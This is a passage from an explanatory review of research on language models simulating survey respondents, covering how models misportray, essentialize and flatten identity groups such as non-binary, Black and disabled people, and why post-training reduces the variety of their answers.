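Insiders' answers and outsiders' imitations were also often close, and in many cases the difference was not statistically significant, though it was clearer for some groups, such as Black women. A model can be reliably closer to outsiders even when they differ only slightly from insiders. The similarity measures show which of the two the model resembles more, but a researcher has to read the answers to judge whether the difference would change a decision.

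Some participants may have used a chatbot to write their answers. One of the researchers read several sets of answers to the question about life in the group and marked those that seemed to come from a chatbot. Among the outsiders, 8 of 100 imitations of women and 6 of 100 imitations of non-binary people looked suspicious, compared with none and 2 among the insiders. These answers stayed in the data. They would barely change an average over 100 people, but they could easily be the closest match for many of a model's answers, which would make the model look like an outsider. Only two of the six measures rely on the closest match, so this could account for at most 8 of the 16 comparisons for non-binary people. For men and Millennials, the suspicious answers were more common among insiders, which would tend to hide misportrayal.

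The insiders were also people who take paid surveys online. Blind people who rarely use the internet had little chance of taking part, and their views are the least likely to appear in training text. The study cannot show how well a model would simulate them, or anyone outside the United States.

### What newer models do

The four models are now more than three years old, and two of them were small even in 2023. Nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison, with insiders' answers, outsiders' imitations and open-ended questions, on models from 2025 or 2026. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper on when simulations can count as behavioral evidence, still cites the original result on this point. It also cites a study in which models reproduced the main effects of 77% of experiments, but only 42% of experiments on socially sensitive topics such as race or gender.

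*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026), the closest study to a replication, points the other way. It used 120 online comments, each judged toxic or not by at least 50 members of a gender group. Other people, both insiders and outsiders, and several recent models then estimated what percentage of the group would find each comment toxic. Human outsiders were less accurate than insiders, especially when women guessed men's judgments. But a single model estimate was more accurate than a single human guess, even an insider's, and about as accurate as the average of three to five members' own judgments.

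The last comparison is less surprising than it sounds, because one person's opinion is a poor guide to a group's average. Suppose 60% of women find a comment toxic. One woman's own judgment counts as either 0 or 1, so using it to estimate 0.6 gives an average squared error of 0.24. A model that guesses 50% has a squared error of only 0.01. The woman's larger error doesn't mean she made a mistake, since she was speaking for herself. Amin and colleagues asked the models to estimate the group's average, while Wang and colleagues asked them to speak as a member of the group. Labeling comments is also the kind of task on which the 2023 models showed no misportrayal. Amin and colleagues do not claim that the models have lived experience, and they expect people to remain indispensable for very specific or underrepresented groups.

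A larger study suggests that labeling is not always safe either. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested 23 open-weight models on 7,210 texts that 971 people had rated for politeness, intimacy or offensiveness. With no persona prompt, the models matched White and college-educated raters best. Adding a rater's demographic profile moved the models' ratings closer to the real ratings of majority groups and further from those of minority groups. This effect was strongest for offensiveness, and it grew when profiles combined two traits. A researcher who adds "Black woman" to a prompt to represent Black women better may therefore get ratings further from theirs than without the label.

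Occhipinti and colleagues also compared 11 models before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The uneven effect of the profiles appeared only in the tuned versions. If outsiders' writing in the training text were the whole explanation, the untuned models should show the effect too. The study collected no imitations from outsiders, so it can't show whether the tuned models were moving toward an outsider's view of minority groups or only away from the groups' own views. But the result makes post-training a plausible second cause of misportrayal, and developers can change post-training more easily than they can find out who wrote the training text.

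### Names instead of labels

If a label leads a model to draw on writing about a group, a name might work better, because authors sign their work with names. Wang and colleagues replaced "a Black man" with "Darnell Pierre" or "DeShawn Washington", and also used two names each for Black women, White men and White women. With names, the simulated answers for Black men and women were often closer to the insiders' answers, but still differed from them. There were exceptions, such as Black men on Llama 2. Names helped less for White men and women.

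The instruction changed along with the label, from asking for a perspective to telling the model to "speak exactly like" the named person. In a separate check on one question, such wording changes made little difference for three of the four models but some difference for GPT-3.5, so the names probably caused most of the improvement.

In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) gave five open models personas with titles and surnames such as "Ms. Garcia" and had the personas describe themselves. They counted the words that appeared much more often for a group than for White or male personas, such as "resilience" for Black personas and "heritage" for Hispanic ones. Names produced fewer of these words than explicit labels did. An interview format, in which the persona states its race and gender in reply to an interviewer's questions, also produced fewer. Some models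 switched to another language when told to be Hispanic, although the whole prompt was in English, and using names nearly eliminated this.

Fewer stereotyped words do not necessarily mean a more accurate portrait, since an identity that the prompt only hints at may simply have less effect on the output. On real survey questions, using names instead of explicit labels did not clearly improve accuracy. For the best model, the average distance from real people's answers was 0.14 with names and between 0.12 and 0.14 with explicit labels, while random answers would score about 0.25. Names can also mislead, as when one model described "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", a surname the researchers had chosen as typical of Black Americans, as a history enthusiast from Paris. Lutz and colleagues do not recommend replacing human respondents with models, even when using the better prompts.

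A name alone does not indicate that someone is blind or non-binary, and those are the groups the 2023 models misportrayed most consistently. Lutz and colleagues signaled non-binary gender by putting the title "Mx." before the surname, but no title indicates blindness.

### When identity explains too much

Essentializing means treating an identity as a fixed trait that determines what its holders think. A model can do this even when it gets a group's general leaning right. For example, if women favor a gun law slightly more often than men do, a model that has every woman support the law and every man oppose it has the correct direction but makes a small difference absolute.

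Wang and colleagues argue that a model tends to sound like an outsider when the persona prompt gives it an identity and little else. When GPT-4 wrote as a Black woman, its answers included "Hey girl!" and "Hey sis". When it wrote as a White man, they included "Hey buddy" and "Hey mate". For researchers who only want varied answers, Wang and colleagues recommend prompts based on behavior or political views instead.

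Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) measured the problem on newer models in *When Synthetic Users Fail*. They gave two Claude models and two Llama models the demographic profiles of real respondents to an American survey and an international one. For each question, they then calculated how much of the variation in answers a trait explains:

η² = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups)

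The result is 0 if knowing the trait doesn't help predict the answer and 1 if the trait fully determines it. Political leaning explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' views on gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% among real people and up to 67% in the models. Larger models did no better than small ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 generally exaggerated more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

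η² can be high because groups differ a lot from each other or because people within each group differ little. If the variation between groups is 1 and the variation within them is 9, η² is 0.10. If the variation within groups falls to 0.5, η² rises to 0.67, even though the groups are no further apart. The models' answers do vary too little within groups, but this can't be the whole explanation. When Chen and colleagues compared the groups directly, the typical gap between groups in Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers was 2.3 times the real one on the American survey and 2.5 times on the international one. On whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, real respondents with different levels of education differed by less than 5 percentage points, while the simulated ones differed by 74.

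In an example from Occhipinti and colleagues, four men and four women rated how offensive they found a comment attacking men who make laws about women's bodies. Both groups averaged 0.375 on a scale from 0 to 1. One Llama model's answers averaged about 0.36 when the prompt described a man and 0.05 when it described a woman. The model gave an 84% probability to a woman finding the comment "not offensive at all", but one of the four real women had called it very offensive. Eight people are too few to prove anything about men and women, but the model's confidence about women had no basis in their answers.

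Open-ended questions give models even more room to write about identity. For *A Tale of Two Identities*, an audit published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 126 Americans six questions about themselves, their average day, their values, their skills and their hopes. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions as personas matched to the participants. Each model received four versions of every person's profile, from race alone to race with age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status, for a total of 1,512 synthetic personas.

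The human participants wrote mostly about work, family, friends and things they liked, whatever their race. Race was the dominant theme in the personas' writing, even when the prompt supplied the full profile. Compared with White personas, Black personas used words such as "Atlanta", "resilience" and "jazz" unusually often, Hispanic personas "abuela" and "salsa", and Asian personas "immigrant" and "kimchi". Distinctive words among the real Asian participants included "math", "anime" and "games". These would also be stereotypes if a model had produced them, but the participants chose the words themselves.

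The comparison is not quite even, because the survey invited people to describe themselves without drawing attention to their race, while every persona prompt named a race. A real person told to write "as a Black woman" might also have said more about being Black. But silicon sampling normally names the identity in the prompt, so a researcher who uses it will get answers with the same emphasis on race.

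The portraits were also flattering. On a scale of emotional tone from −1 to 1, the Hispanic personas averaged 0.81 and the real Hispanic participants averaged 0.48. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call this benevolent bias, because praise for strength and cultural pride still confines people to a fixed role. The praise also makes the stereotype harder to notice for a reader who checks only for insults.

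Models can rate a group much more negatively when they describe it from the outside. In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues collected impressions of 50 groups, each defined by a combination of identities, from 193 people and five open models. The models rated marginalized groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than the people did, and privileged groups, such as White heterosexual men, more positively. The average distance between the models' and the people's ratings was one and a half to two times a baseline taken from the human ratings.

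The models also matched human ratings much less well for some groups than for others. Khan and colleagues compared the quality of the match across groups and set four-fifths as the lowest acceptable ratio. All five models fell below it on disability, race, nationality, language and socioeconomic status. The human raters may have softened their ratings out of politeness, which would explain part of the gap. The models were also rating groups rather than speaking as members, so the result is not strictly misportrayal. But it suggests that a warm self-description from a simulated respondent is no evidence that the model associates good things with the group.

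## When a group's differences disappear

Flattening means that simulated answers vary less within a group than real members' answers do. When Wang and colleagues asked language models what it is like to be non-binary in American society, the answers often described the hardship of having one's pronouns ignored, and a hundred of them would tell a reader little more than the first few. Many non-binary people would recognize that hardship, but the real participants' accounts varied more. One wrote, "I identify as transmasculine and use both he/him and they/them pronouns." Another described misconceptions about who "qualifies" as non-binary.

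### Why small subgroups vanish first

Suppose 60% of a group give one answer to a question, 30% a second, 8% a third and 2% a fourth. A model that has learned these shares but gives too much weight to likely answers might square each probability and rescale the results, as a temperature of 0.5 does. The shares become 79%, 20%, 1.4% and 0.09%. The second answer loses about a third of its share, but the fourth loses more than nine-tenths. In a sample of 1,000, the expected number of people giving the fourth answer falls from 20 to about one.

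In *Survey Respondent Surrogates?* (2024), Zhou, Yu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 draw random samples of the US population. The samples included American Indians, Alaska Natives and people of more than one race at a temperature of 1, but not at 0 or 0.5. Even at 1, the oldest person in a sample of 200 was 65 or 70, depending on the prompt.

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a paper on variety in models' output, uses the term erasure for cases where a vague prompt produces mostly members of the majority. A researcher can prevent this by taking the profiles from a census or, as Sun and colleagues did, from an election survey. But people who fit the same profile still differ. "A blind woman of 45" may have been born blind or have lost her sight last year, and she may or may not read braille. If the profile leaves out these details, any variety in the answers has to come from the model, and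 a model that favors the typical case will give the typical blind woman's answer every time.

### How much variety goes missing

Wang and colleagues compared the 100 insiders' answers for each identity with 100 simulated ones on four measures of variety. One was the share of words and word pairs in an answer that hardly any other answer contained. Two used Sentence-BERT, which turns texts into lists of numbers, to measure how far apart the answers were in meaning. The last was how many of the five points on the rating scale appeared among the 100 answers. For nearly every model, identity and measure, the simulated answers varied less than the human ones. Answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were especially uniform and typically covered only three of the five points.

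The count of three may be partly an artifact of the rating instructions. GPT-3.5 rated the models' answers, and its instructions gave examples only for points 1, 3 and 5, so it may have avoided 2 and 4. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the examples could have biased the ratings, though the other measures don't depend on them.

Measures based on meaning have a different weakness. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) shows that answers to the same prompt get high similarity scores even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic, a language, a length and a chatty style. Wang and colleagues avoid much of this problem by comparing the model's answers with those of people who answered the same question. This doesn't correct for the shared style, so a hundred answers from one chatbot may still look more alike than the opinions in them are.

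Fixed-choice surveys avoid both difficulties, because researchers can calculate the spread directly from the answers, but the results are no better. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* found that simulated samples had a smaller spread than the World Values Survey, a long-running international study, on every item. On average, they kept 23% or 24% of the real standard deviation, depending on the sampling method. The main exception was homosexuality in Singapore, where they kept 66% to 70%. The paper attributes this to the models treating homosexuality as the country's only active moral dispute.

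A preregistered test, *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), also found that simulated respondents ranked 22 candidate questions by average answer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71, but agreed with each other more than people did. They also missed some differences between subgroups. City residents kept their windows open longer than people in the surrounding county, but the simulation showed almost no difference. It also showed Black respondents opening their windows for less time than White respondents, when the real difference was small and in the opposite direction.

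Larger models haven't solved the problem either. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) gave three recent models the profiles of real Americans, including their party. On one survey, the spread of answers within each party was about 60% of the real spread with a small Gemma model and less than half with GPT-6.1-Sol, the most extreme of the three. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because GPT-6.1-Sol answered all of a persona's questions in a single call.

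### Whether the training loss is to blame

Wang and colleagues trace flattening to cross-entropy, the measure of error used in training. They argue that it rewards a model for producing the more likely output, which discourages a wide range of answers. If they are right, every model trained this way will flatten groups, however good it becomes.

A small calculation tests the argument. Suppose that a share p of a group agrees with a statement and the rest disagree, and that the model gives "agree" a probability of q. Its average cross-entropy is

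L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If 70% of the group agrees, the results are as follows.

| Probability the model gives "agree" | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 |

The loss is lowest when q equals p, for any value of p. A model that gives "agree" a 99% probability has a much higher loss than one that reports the true split, and a higher loss than one that guesses 50%, because its loss is very large for the 30% who disagree. Cross-entropy therefore penalizes overconfidence. Always choosing the trained model's most likely answer would flatten a group, but Wang and colleagues did not do this. They sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

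A weaker version of their argument holds. Cross-entropy penalizes a model only slightly when a small subgroup disappears from its answers. Suppose that 1% of a group gives some unusual answer and the model gives it a probability of only 0.1%. The extra loss is about 0.014 nats, compared with 0.78 nats for the overconfident model in the table. A model has limited capacity, and getting such a rare answer right reduces its loss very little.

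This can't explain the post-trained model, described earlier, that gave the same answer in 200 separate calls but correctly stated the split as 70 to 30. That model had learned the distribution but didn't sample from it. Wang and colleagues' experiment could not separate the effect of the loss from that of post-training, because all four of their models had gone through some form of post-training. Even Wizard Vicuna Uncensored had learned from examples of helpful answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that post-training made the two GPT models especially flat.

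### What post-training changes

Researchers study the effects of post-training by comparing a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with later versions of the same model. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) compared Llama 3.1 70B with the Tulu 3 models built on it, whose developers released a version after each stage of training. The models answered six questions from the World Values Survey as respondents from twelve countries. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of the real answers, so 1 means the model's answers vary as much as the real ones.

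| Version | Spread | Answers that match the real person's |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.22 | 50.3% |
| After learning from example answers | 0.59 | 51.2% |
| After learning from preferences between answers | 0.64 | 49.7% |
| After learning from checkable tasks | 0.60 | 50.6% |

Half the spread disappeared in the first stage, with hardly any gain in accuracy. That stage normally uses cross-entropy too, but the training text is different. The model now learns from instructions, each paired with one polished answer, instead of from the writing of millions of people who disagree. These examples don't teach it that a question can have other good answers.

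Varied answers alone don't make the base model a good simulator. Its spread was too wide, and its answers were on average further from the real ones than those of the later versions. Ziaei ran these tests at a temperature of 0, so all the variety came from differences between the profiles. The base model also needed a different prompt format because it hadn't been trained to chat, and some of its extra spread may be noise.

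Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, had three pairs of base and post-trained models give free-form answers to 59 interview questions about the economy. Another model then sorted the replies into the survey's answer options. In the largest pair, 27% of the base model's answers would have to change to match the real distribution, compared with 43% of the post-trained model's. The post-trained model also had the larger error in the other two pairs. Measured by shared word pairs, the post-trained models' replies were 8 to 14 times as similar to each other as the base models' replies were.

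The base models' error of 27% was no better than that of an even split across the four answer options. They did better on a second measure, which counts a near miss as a smaller error, and they reproduced more faithfully which groups differed from which. They shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled the differences and lost the variety in their replies. *SimBench* (2025) reports that base models are generally more accurate on questions where people disagree, and post-trained models on questions where people agree.

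The effect also appears outside politics and identity. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, tested ten open models on tasks such as choosing the color that goes best with "chalk" or "obligation". Human participants had picked from 88 colors, twice for each word, so the researchers could distinguish disagreement between people from inconsistency in one person's answers. No model's simulated population was as varied as the human one on this task. Versions trained on human or artificial preferences were mostly at least as uniform as their counterparts without that training, except for some Gemma models when the temperature changed.

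Murthy and colleagues found a loss of variety at the preference stage, while Ziaei found that the stage before it caused nearly all the loss. Preference training could narrow answers because it rewards them one at a time. If raters slightly prefer one answer, a model gets the highest reward by always giving it, unless the developer penalizes the model for drifting too far from its earlier version. Developers use different examples and penalties, so the stage that reduces variety most may differ between models. The evidence that post-training as a whole reduces variety is much stronger than the evidence for any one stage, but it comes from open models, since the companies behind the leading models don't release their base versions.

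### What a persona leaves open

The less detail a persona prompt gives, the more the people who fit it differ, and the more an accurate simulation of them would have to vary. Short prompts should therefore lead to more varied answers, so their lack of detail doesn't explain why the answers are so alike.

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès measured how far models depart from this. They wrote a persona for each of 14,000 people from 28 countries in the European Social Survey, based on that person's attributes, and compared the model's answers to 15 attitude questions with the person's own. The profile explained 19% of the variation in the real answers. The rest came from differences between people with the same profile and from the ordinary inconsistency of survey answers. The table gives all variation as a percentage of the human total. The models' figures in the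 last two columns are approximate because they come from dividing the paper's two averages.

| | Explained by the profile | Not explained by the profile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 19 | 81 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | about 27 | about 89 |
| GPT-5-mini | 47 | about 17 | about 64 |

Gemini's answers varied almost as much overall as people's did, but most of that variation was between profiles. Simulated respondents with the same profile were far too similar, which a check on the total spread would have largely missed. Asking the models again added only 12% as much variation as the profile leaves unexplained in people. The models' answers to different questions were also too closely correlated. The 15 answers varied along about five independent dimensions in the models, compared with nearly ten among people.

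As a result, the simulated answers correlated more strongly with the typical answer for a profile (0.59 and 0.55) than real people's answers did (0.44). Their correlation with the answers of the person behind the profile was only 0.28 and 0.26. The models' answers resembled guesses at the typical answer based on a few cues. Such a guess is sensible for a single unknown person, but 14,000 of them do not reproduce the variation in a population.

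Wang and colleagues' test was harder still because they repeated an identical prompt 100 times, so all the variety had to come from the model's random choice of words. A survey with many different profiles will look more varied, even if the answers for each profile vary just as little.

Scarce or repetitive text is another possible cause. If only a few members of a group write online, or if the articles that name the group mostly cover one theme, even a perfectly trained model will reproduce that narrow range. This probably partly explains the pronoun example. But the models in Wang and colleagues' study also flattened the differences among men and among White people, whose writing is plentiful.

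Ziaei's results suggest that scarcity matters more in combination with post-training. The gap between Western, wealthy countries and the rest appeared during post-training, although the underlying text was the same. Ziaei then trained one of the Tulu models further on real survey answers from all twelve countries. It became the most accurate model in the study, but its answers for Nigeria had only 11% of the real spread, compared with 70% to 87% for the Western, wealthy countries, even though its training had included thousands of real Nigerian answers to other questions. A smaller Qwen model showed only a slight gap, so the pattern isn't universal.

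### Whether models flatten some groups more than others

Psychologists have long known that people tend to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. Later work found that people also generally see low-status groups as more uniform than dominant ones. In *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 has the same tendency, which they call homogeneity bias. They had it write 52,000 short texts, such as stories, biographies and social media profiles, about American men and women of four racial or ethnic groups. They measured how similar the texts about each group were to one another.

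The model's texts about African Americans were 0.33 standard deviations more alike than its texts about White Americans. The difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. A difference of 0.33 means that a random pair of texts about African Americans would be more similar than a random pair about White Americans roughly 60% of the time. Texts about women were only 0.037 standard deviations more alike than texts about men, and among White Americans they were no more alike. The model wrote about these groups in the third person rather than answering as their members, and the study had no human-written texts for comparison.

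Later studies have given conflicting results. *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (Lee and Jeon, 2025) found the bias again in five of six newer models. It also found very little sign that the models were simply more certain about their next word when writing about minorities. But *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), which measured variety without first turning the texts into numbers, found that the bias changed with the topic and wording of the prompt, and that there was no overall difference between groups.

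The second result raises the possibility that the racial difference comes from the program that measures similarity, not from the language model. Lee and colleagues found the same racial differences with several such programs, but the programs were closely related and could share a bias. The results for newer models rely on the same kind of measurement, so the claim that models reduce variety among American minorities more than among White Americans remains unsettled. The general loss of variety doesn't depend on that claim, and neither does the gap between countries in Ziaei's study, which comes from fixed-choice answers.

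### Attempts to put the variety back

Wang and colleagues tried to make GPT-4's answers more varied by raising the temperature, testing it on the four combinations of race and gender. At 1.2, the answers still varied less than people's. At 1.4, they became incoherent, with phrases such as "cutramTes frequently sandwiched". They reached human levels on the measure of rare words only at this setting, because the incoherent text contained many rare words, and they still fell short on the three other measures.

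The formula for temperature shows why raising it works so badly. If post-training has turned a real split of 70 to 30 into 99 to 1, a temperature of 1.4 brings it back only to about 96 to 4. Restoring the original split would take a temperature of about 5.4, which would scramble the other words in a written answer. In Ziaei's most accurate model, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed fewer than 4% of the answers and increased the spread from 0.50 to 0.51. Grief-Albert and colleagues ran their post-trained models at 1.5 and still got the uniform replies described above.

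Researchers have also tried to get more varied answers by changing the prompt. Wang and colleagues added a reminder that being a Black woman "is only one part of your identity", then asked where the persona liked to go on vacation. The answers with and without the reminder largely overlapped. Murthy and colleagues got more variety by adding unrelated, randomly shuffled text to the prompt than by using personas or adjusting the temperature. Random text may move a model away from its usual answer, but it contains no information about what the missing people think, so there is no reason to expect the new answers to reflect their views.

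A researcher can instead ask the model to state the whole distribution, as in the example with the 70 to 30 split. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' tests, post-trained models were usually better at this than base models. Claude Opus 4.6 had an error of 14%, about half the error from guessing an even split. This method uses what the model has learned about disagreement within a group, but it produces percentages rather than simulated respondents, so it can't supply a hundred accounts of using a hospital website without sight.

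Training a model on real survey answers improves its accuracy but tends to make flattening worse. In Ziaei's data, a program that always gave the most common answer in each country would be right 63% of the time, more often than any of the models, but its answers within a country would have no spread. Training a model to get individual answers right makes it behave more like that program. Ziaei therefore tried a reward based on the distribution of answers, but the spread of the model trained this way fell from 0.73 to 0.21. Mixing a trained model's answers with those of a model that hadn't had this training worked somewhat better, raising the spread from 0.51 to 0.62 overall, but only to 0.36 for Nigeria. Some researchers instead give the model much more information about each person, such as a long interview.

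Researchers who only want a wide range of ideas don't need identity labels. Wang and colleagues asked four models to comment on a friend's move to another planet, list possible harms of an app for renting personalities, and discuss technology in therapy. They collected 99 answers for each kind of persona. Some personas included a race, gender, age group or disability, while others included a political leaning, a personality type, a star sign or random details such as "i have a cat named george". Random details gave the widest range of answers on three of the models, and star signs and personality types did well on the fourth.

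One measure overstated the advantage of random details because the cat and similar facts appeared in the answers. The test also didn't compare the answers with people's, so it shows how many different ideas a prompt produces, not whether real users would have them. A designer may still need a particular group's ideas, for example about the problems blind people would have with a new app. Wang and colleagues consider identity relevant to the answer in such cases, and the evidence of misportrayal and flattening fully applies to them.

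## What models write when told to be a disabled person

A simulated respondent can make life with a disability sound bleaker than disabled people find it, as people without the disability usually do, or it can leave out most of what makes that life hard. Models seem to make both errors, depending on the task. When asked for a social media post, they nearly always write as a cheerful disabled person. When given a questionnaire, they describe someone with less education, less money and a less satisfying life than other simulated people.

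### Simulated posts and real ones

Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026), in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, compared posts that GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral 8x7B wrote as disabled people with posts by disabled Reddit users. Each prompt told the model to imagine being a person with a disability, autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy or depression, and to introduce themselves on social media. It also gave the model one of six tasks, which were to share experiences of the disability, describe that day's emotions, thoughts or activities, ask the community a question, or comment on the day's events. The researchers ran each of the 36 prompts ten times per model, giving 360 posts from each. They gave no further details about the person, because a fuller profile might have steered the models toward particular stereotypes. The models all dated from 2023 or 2024 and ran at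 a temperature of 1.

The real posts came from a general disability forum and forums for the same five conditions. Relatives and doctors write there too, so the researchers had a model pick out posts in which people described their own disability, and three people checked the selection. About 1,250 posts remained.

One program scored each post's tone from −1 to 1, based on its positive and negative words, and counted scores above 0.05 as positive. Another looked for signs of depression.

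| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Mixtral 8x7B | Reddit users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive posts | 99.7% | 96.4% | between the other two | about 47% |
| Signs of moderate depression | 0% | 4.2% | 0.3% | 26.3% |
| Signs of severe depression | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.4% |

*Do LLMs Authentically Represent Affective Experiences of People with Disabilities* (2025), an earlier paper on the same posts, reports that the models' few posts with signs of depression all came from the personas with depression. Each model wrote 60 posts as a person with depression. The program therefore found signs of depression in 15 of Gemini's 60, one of Mixtral's and none of GPT-4o-mini's. On Reddit, it found them in every forum. Even if all 204 posts from the depression forum showed these signs, at least 36% of the posts from the other five forums must have too.

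The share of positive posts doesn't show how positive they were. A post about hardship counts as positive if its cheerful words outweigh its gloomy ones. Writing as a person with depression, Mixtral described days when it is hard to get out of bed and then praised the "incredible resilience and strength" of the human spirit.

The researchers also looked for words that were much more common in one set of posts than in the other, and kept those that a standard dictionary links to an emotion. The most distinctive words in the models' posts included "share", "community", "unique", "inclusion", "journey" and "grateful". Those in the Reddit posts included "job", "pain", "school", "worse", "doctor" and "hate", with "money", "lawyer" and "debt" further down the list. Positive emotions made up 81% of the emotions linked to the models' distinctive words, and 31% of those linked to the Reddit users'.

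The models did mention hardship, and "frustration", "overwhelming" and "exhaustion" are also among their distinctive words. But they usually made it a stage in a story that moves from a challenge through growth to acceptance. Gemini, writing as an autistic person, described painful noise and tiring conversations, then added, "My autism gives me unique perspectives and talents". A real user of the autism forum wrote "I'm so close to a meltdown at all times" without drawing a lesson from it.

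Part of the difference comes from the task. The prompts asked for introductions, while many people go to Reddit with a problem. "Hello", "introduce" and the name "Alex" were typical of the models' posts, while "advice" and "vent" were typical of the real ones. Disabled people who introduce themselves to strangers might also begin with what they are proud of. A fairer test would have given disabled people the same instruction as the models.

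### Idealization and inspiration porn

Idealization is a portrayal so positive that it leaves out real difficulties. A cheerful post is not necessarily idealized, since many people with serious disabilities say their lives are good. A blind woman can be content and still spend an afternoon struggling with a benefits form that her screen reader can't handle. A portrayal of her is idealized if it includes her contentment but leaves out such difficulties.

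Disability scholars use the term "inspiration porn" for portrayals of disabled people meant mainly to inspire people without disabilities, typically by praising someone's courage in "overcoming" a condition. Bombieri and colleagues object that such stories set a standard of exceptional effort that disabled people then have to meet, and that they draw attention away from obstacles other people could remove. An audience that admires a man for dragging himself up a flight of steps may not ask why there is no ramp. *ABLEIST* (2025), a study of how models write about disabled job candidates, lists inspiration porn as one of eight kinds of harm, alongside tokenism and treating adults like children.

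Not all disabled people object to such portrayals. Bombieri and colleagues point out that one person may like being portrayed as a model of resilience, while another finds it disrespectful to the pain they live with. For a researcher who uses simulated respondents, what the posts leave out matters more than their tone. A health service that read them to find unmet needs would learn a lot about inclusion and awareness but little about pain, money or paperwork.

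### The same kind of persona fills in a questionnaire

In an earlier study, *Mining Impersonification Bias in LLMs via Survey Filling*, two of the same researchers, Bombieri and Rospocher (2025), told four models to act as a person living in the United States and answer 13 multiple-choice questions about themselves. The questions covered topics including age, education, work, earnings and life satisfaction. The models were GPT-4o-mini (wrongly called GPT-4, a larger model, in the 2026 paper), Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2. Some prompts gave no further detail, and others added a trait, such as having a disability. Each model filled in the questionnaire 200 times for each version of the prompt.

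When the prompt added no trait, the models tended to describe much the same person: a White, American-born professional of about 30 with a degree, a full-time job and a life satisfaction of 7 or 8 out of 10. None of these 800 questionnaires listed a disability. When the prompt specified a disability, the typical level of education fell from a bachelor's degree to some college or an associate degree. Earnings fell in most models, and the simulated people often worked shorter hours or not at all. Life satisfaction also fell, most sharply in Gemma 3, where the average dropped from 7.4 to 4.3. Divorced people appeared only among the disabled personas.

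Bombieri and Rospocher describe these changes as stereotypes. To tell whether they are also errors, we would need to compare them with how disabled Americans answer the same questions. The study made that comparison only for age, sex and ethnicity.

| Disabled people who are | US Census | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
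| 65 or older | 42% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| White | 68% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% | 82% |

The models did badly on all three. They correctly made disabled people older than other simulated people, but almost never old enough to retire.

The answers on education, income and life satisfaction, which make the disabled personas look worst off, had no such check. They may be right that disabled people fare worse on these measures. Bombieri and colleagues note in the 2026 paper that disabled people tend to have a lower socio-economic status, and the research on well-being described earlier mostly points the same way. A model that gave disabled people the same earnings as everyone else would probably be less accurate. It is still unknown whether the models exaggerate the differences. A fair test would compare people of the same age, because real disabled Americans are much older than the simulated ones.

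### How a model can be both too cheerful and too bleak

Both studies used GPT-4o-mini, so the difference in their results can't be due only to the choice of model. Much of it arises because the studies compared the simulated disabled people with different groups.

| | Compared with other simulated people | Compared with real disabled people |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | Less joy, more sadness | Much more positive |
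| Questionnaires | Less education, lower earnings in most models, lower life satisfaction | Unknown for these questions |

The first row has an entry in both columns because each model in the 2026 study also wrote 360 posts as "a person". These posts were also almost all positive and showed no signs of depression. For all three models, the disability posts contained a smaller share of words linked to joy and a larger share linked to sadness than the "person" posts did.

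Some of that difference may be an artifact. The emotion dictionary includes the words "disability" and "blindness", so simply naming the writer's condition can change a post's score. One in six of the disabled personas also had depression. The difference in subject matter is harder to explain this way. When told to be "a person", the models wrote about hiking, baking sourdough and working on projects, and used words such as "career" and "productivity" more often. When told to be a disabled person, they wrote more about accessibility, acceptance and strength. Yet "job" was the emotional word most distinctive of real disabled users' posts compared with the models'. In both studies, the models made work a smaller part of life for simulated disabled people than for other simulated people.

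A model could therefore rate everyone's life too highly and still rate disabled people's lives too low relative to other people's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people without disabilities rate their lives at 6 on average and disabled people at 5.5. A model that adds 2 points for everyone and then subtracts 1 for disability gives 8 and 6.5. Its average for disabled people is 1 point too high, and the gap between the groups has tripled from 0.5 to 1.5.

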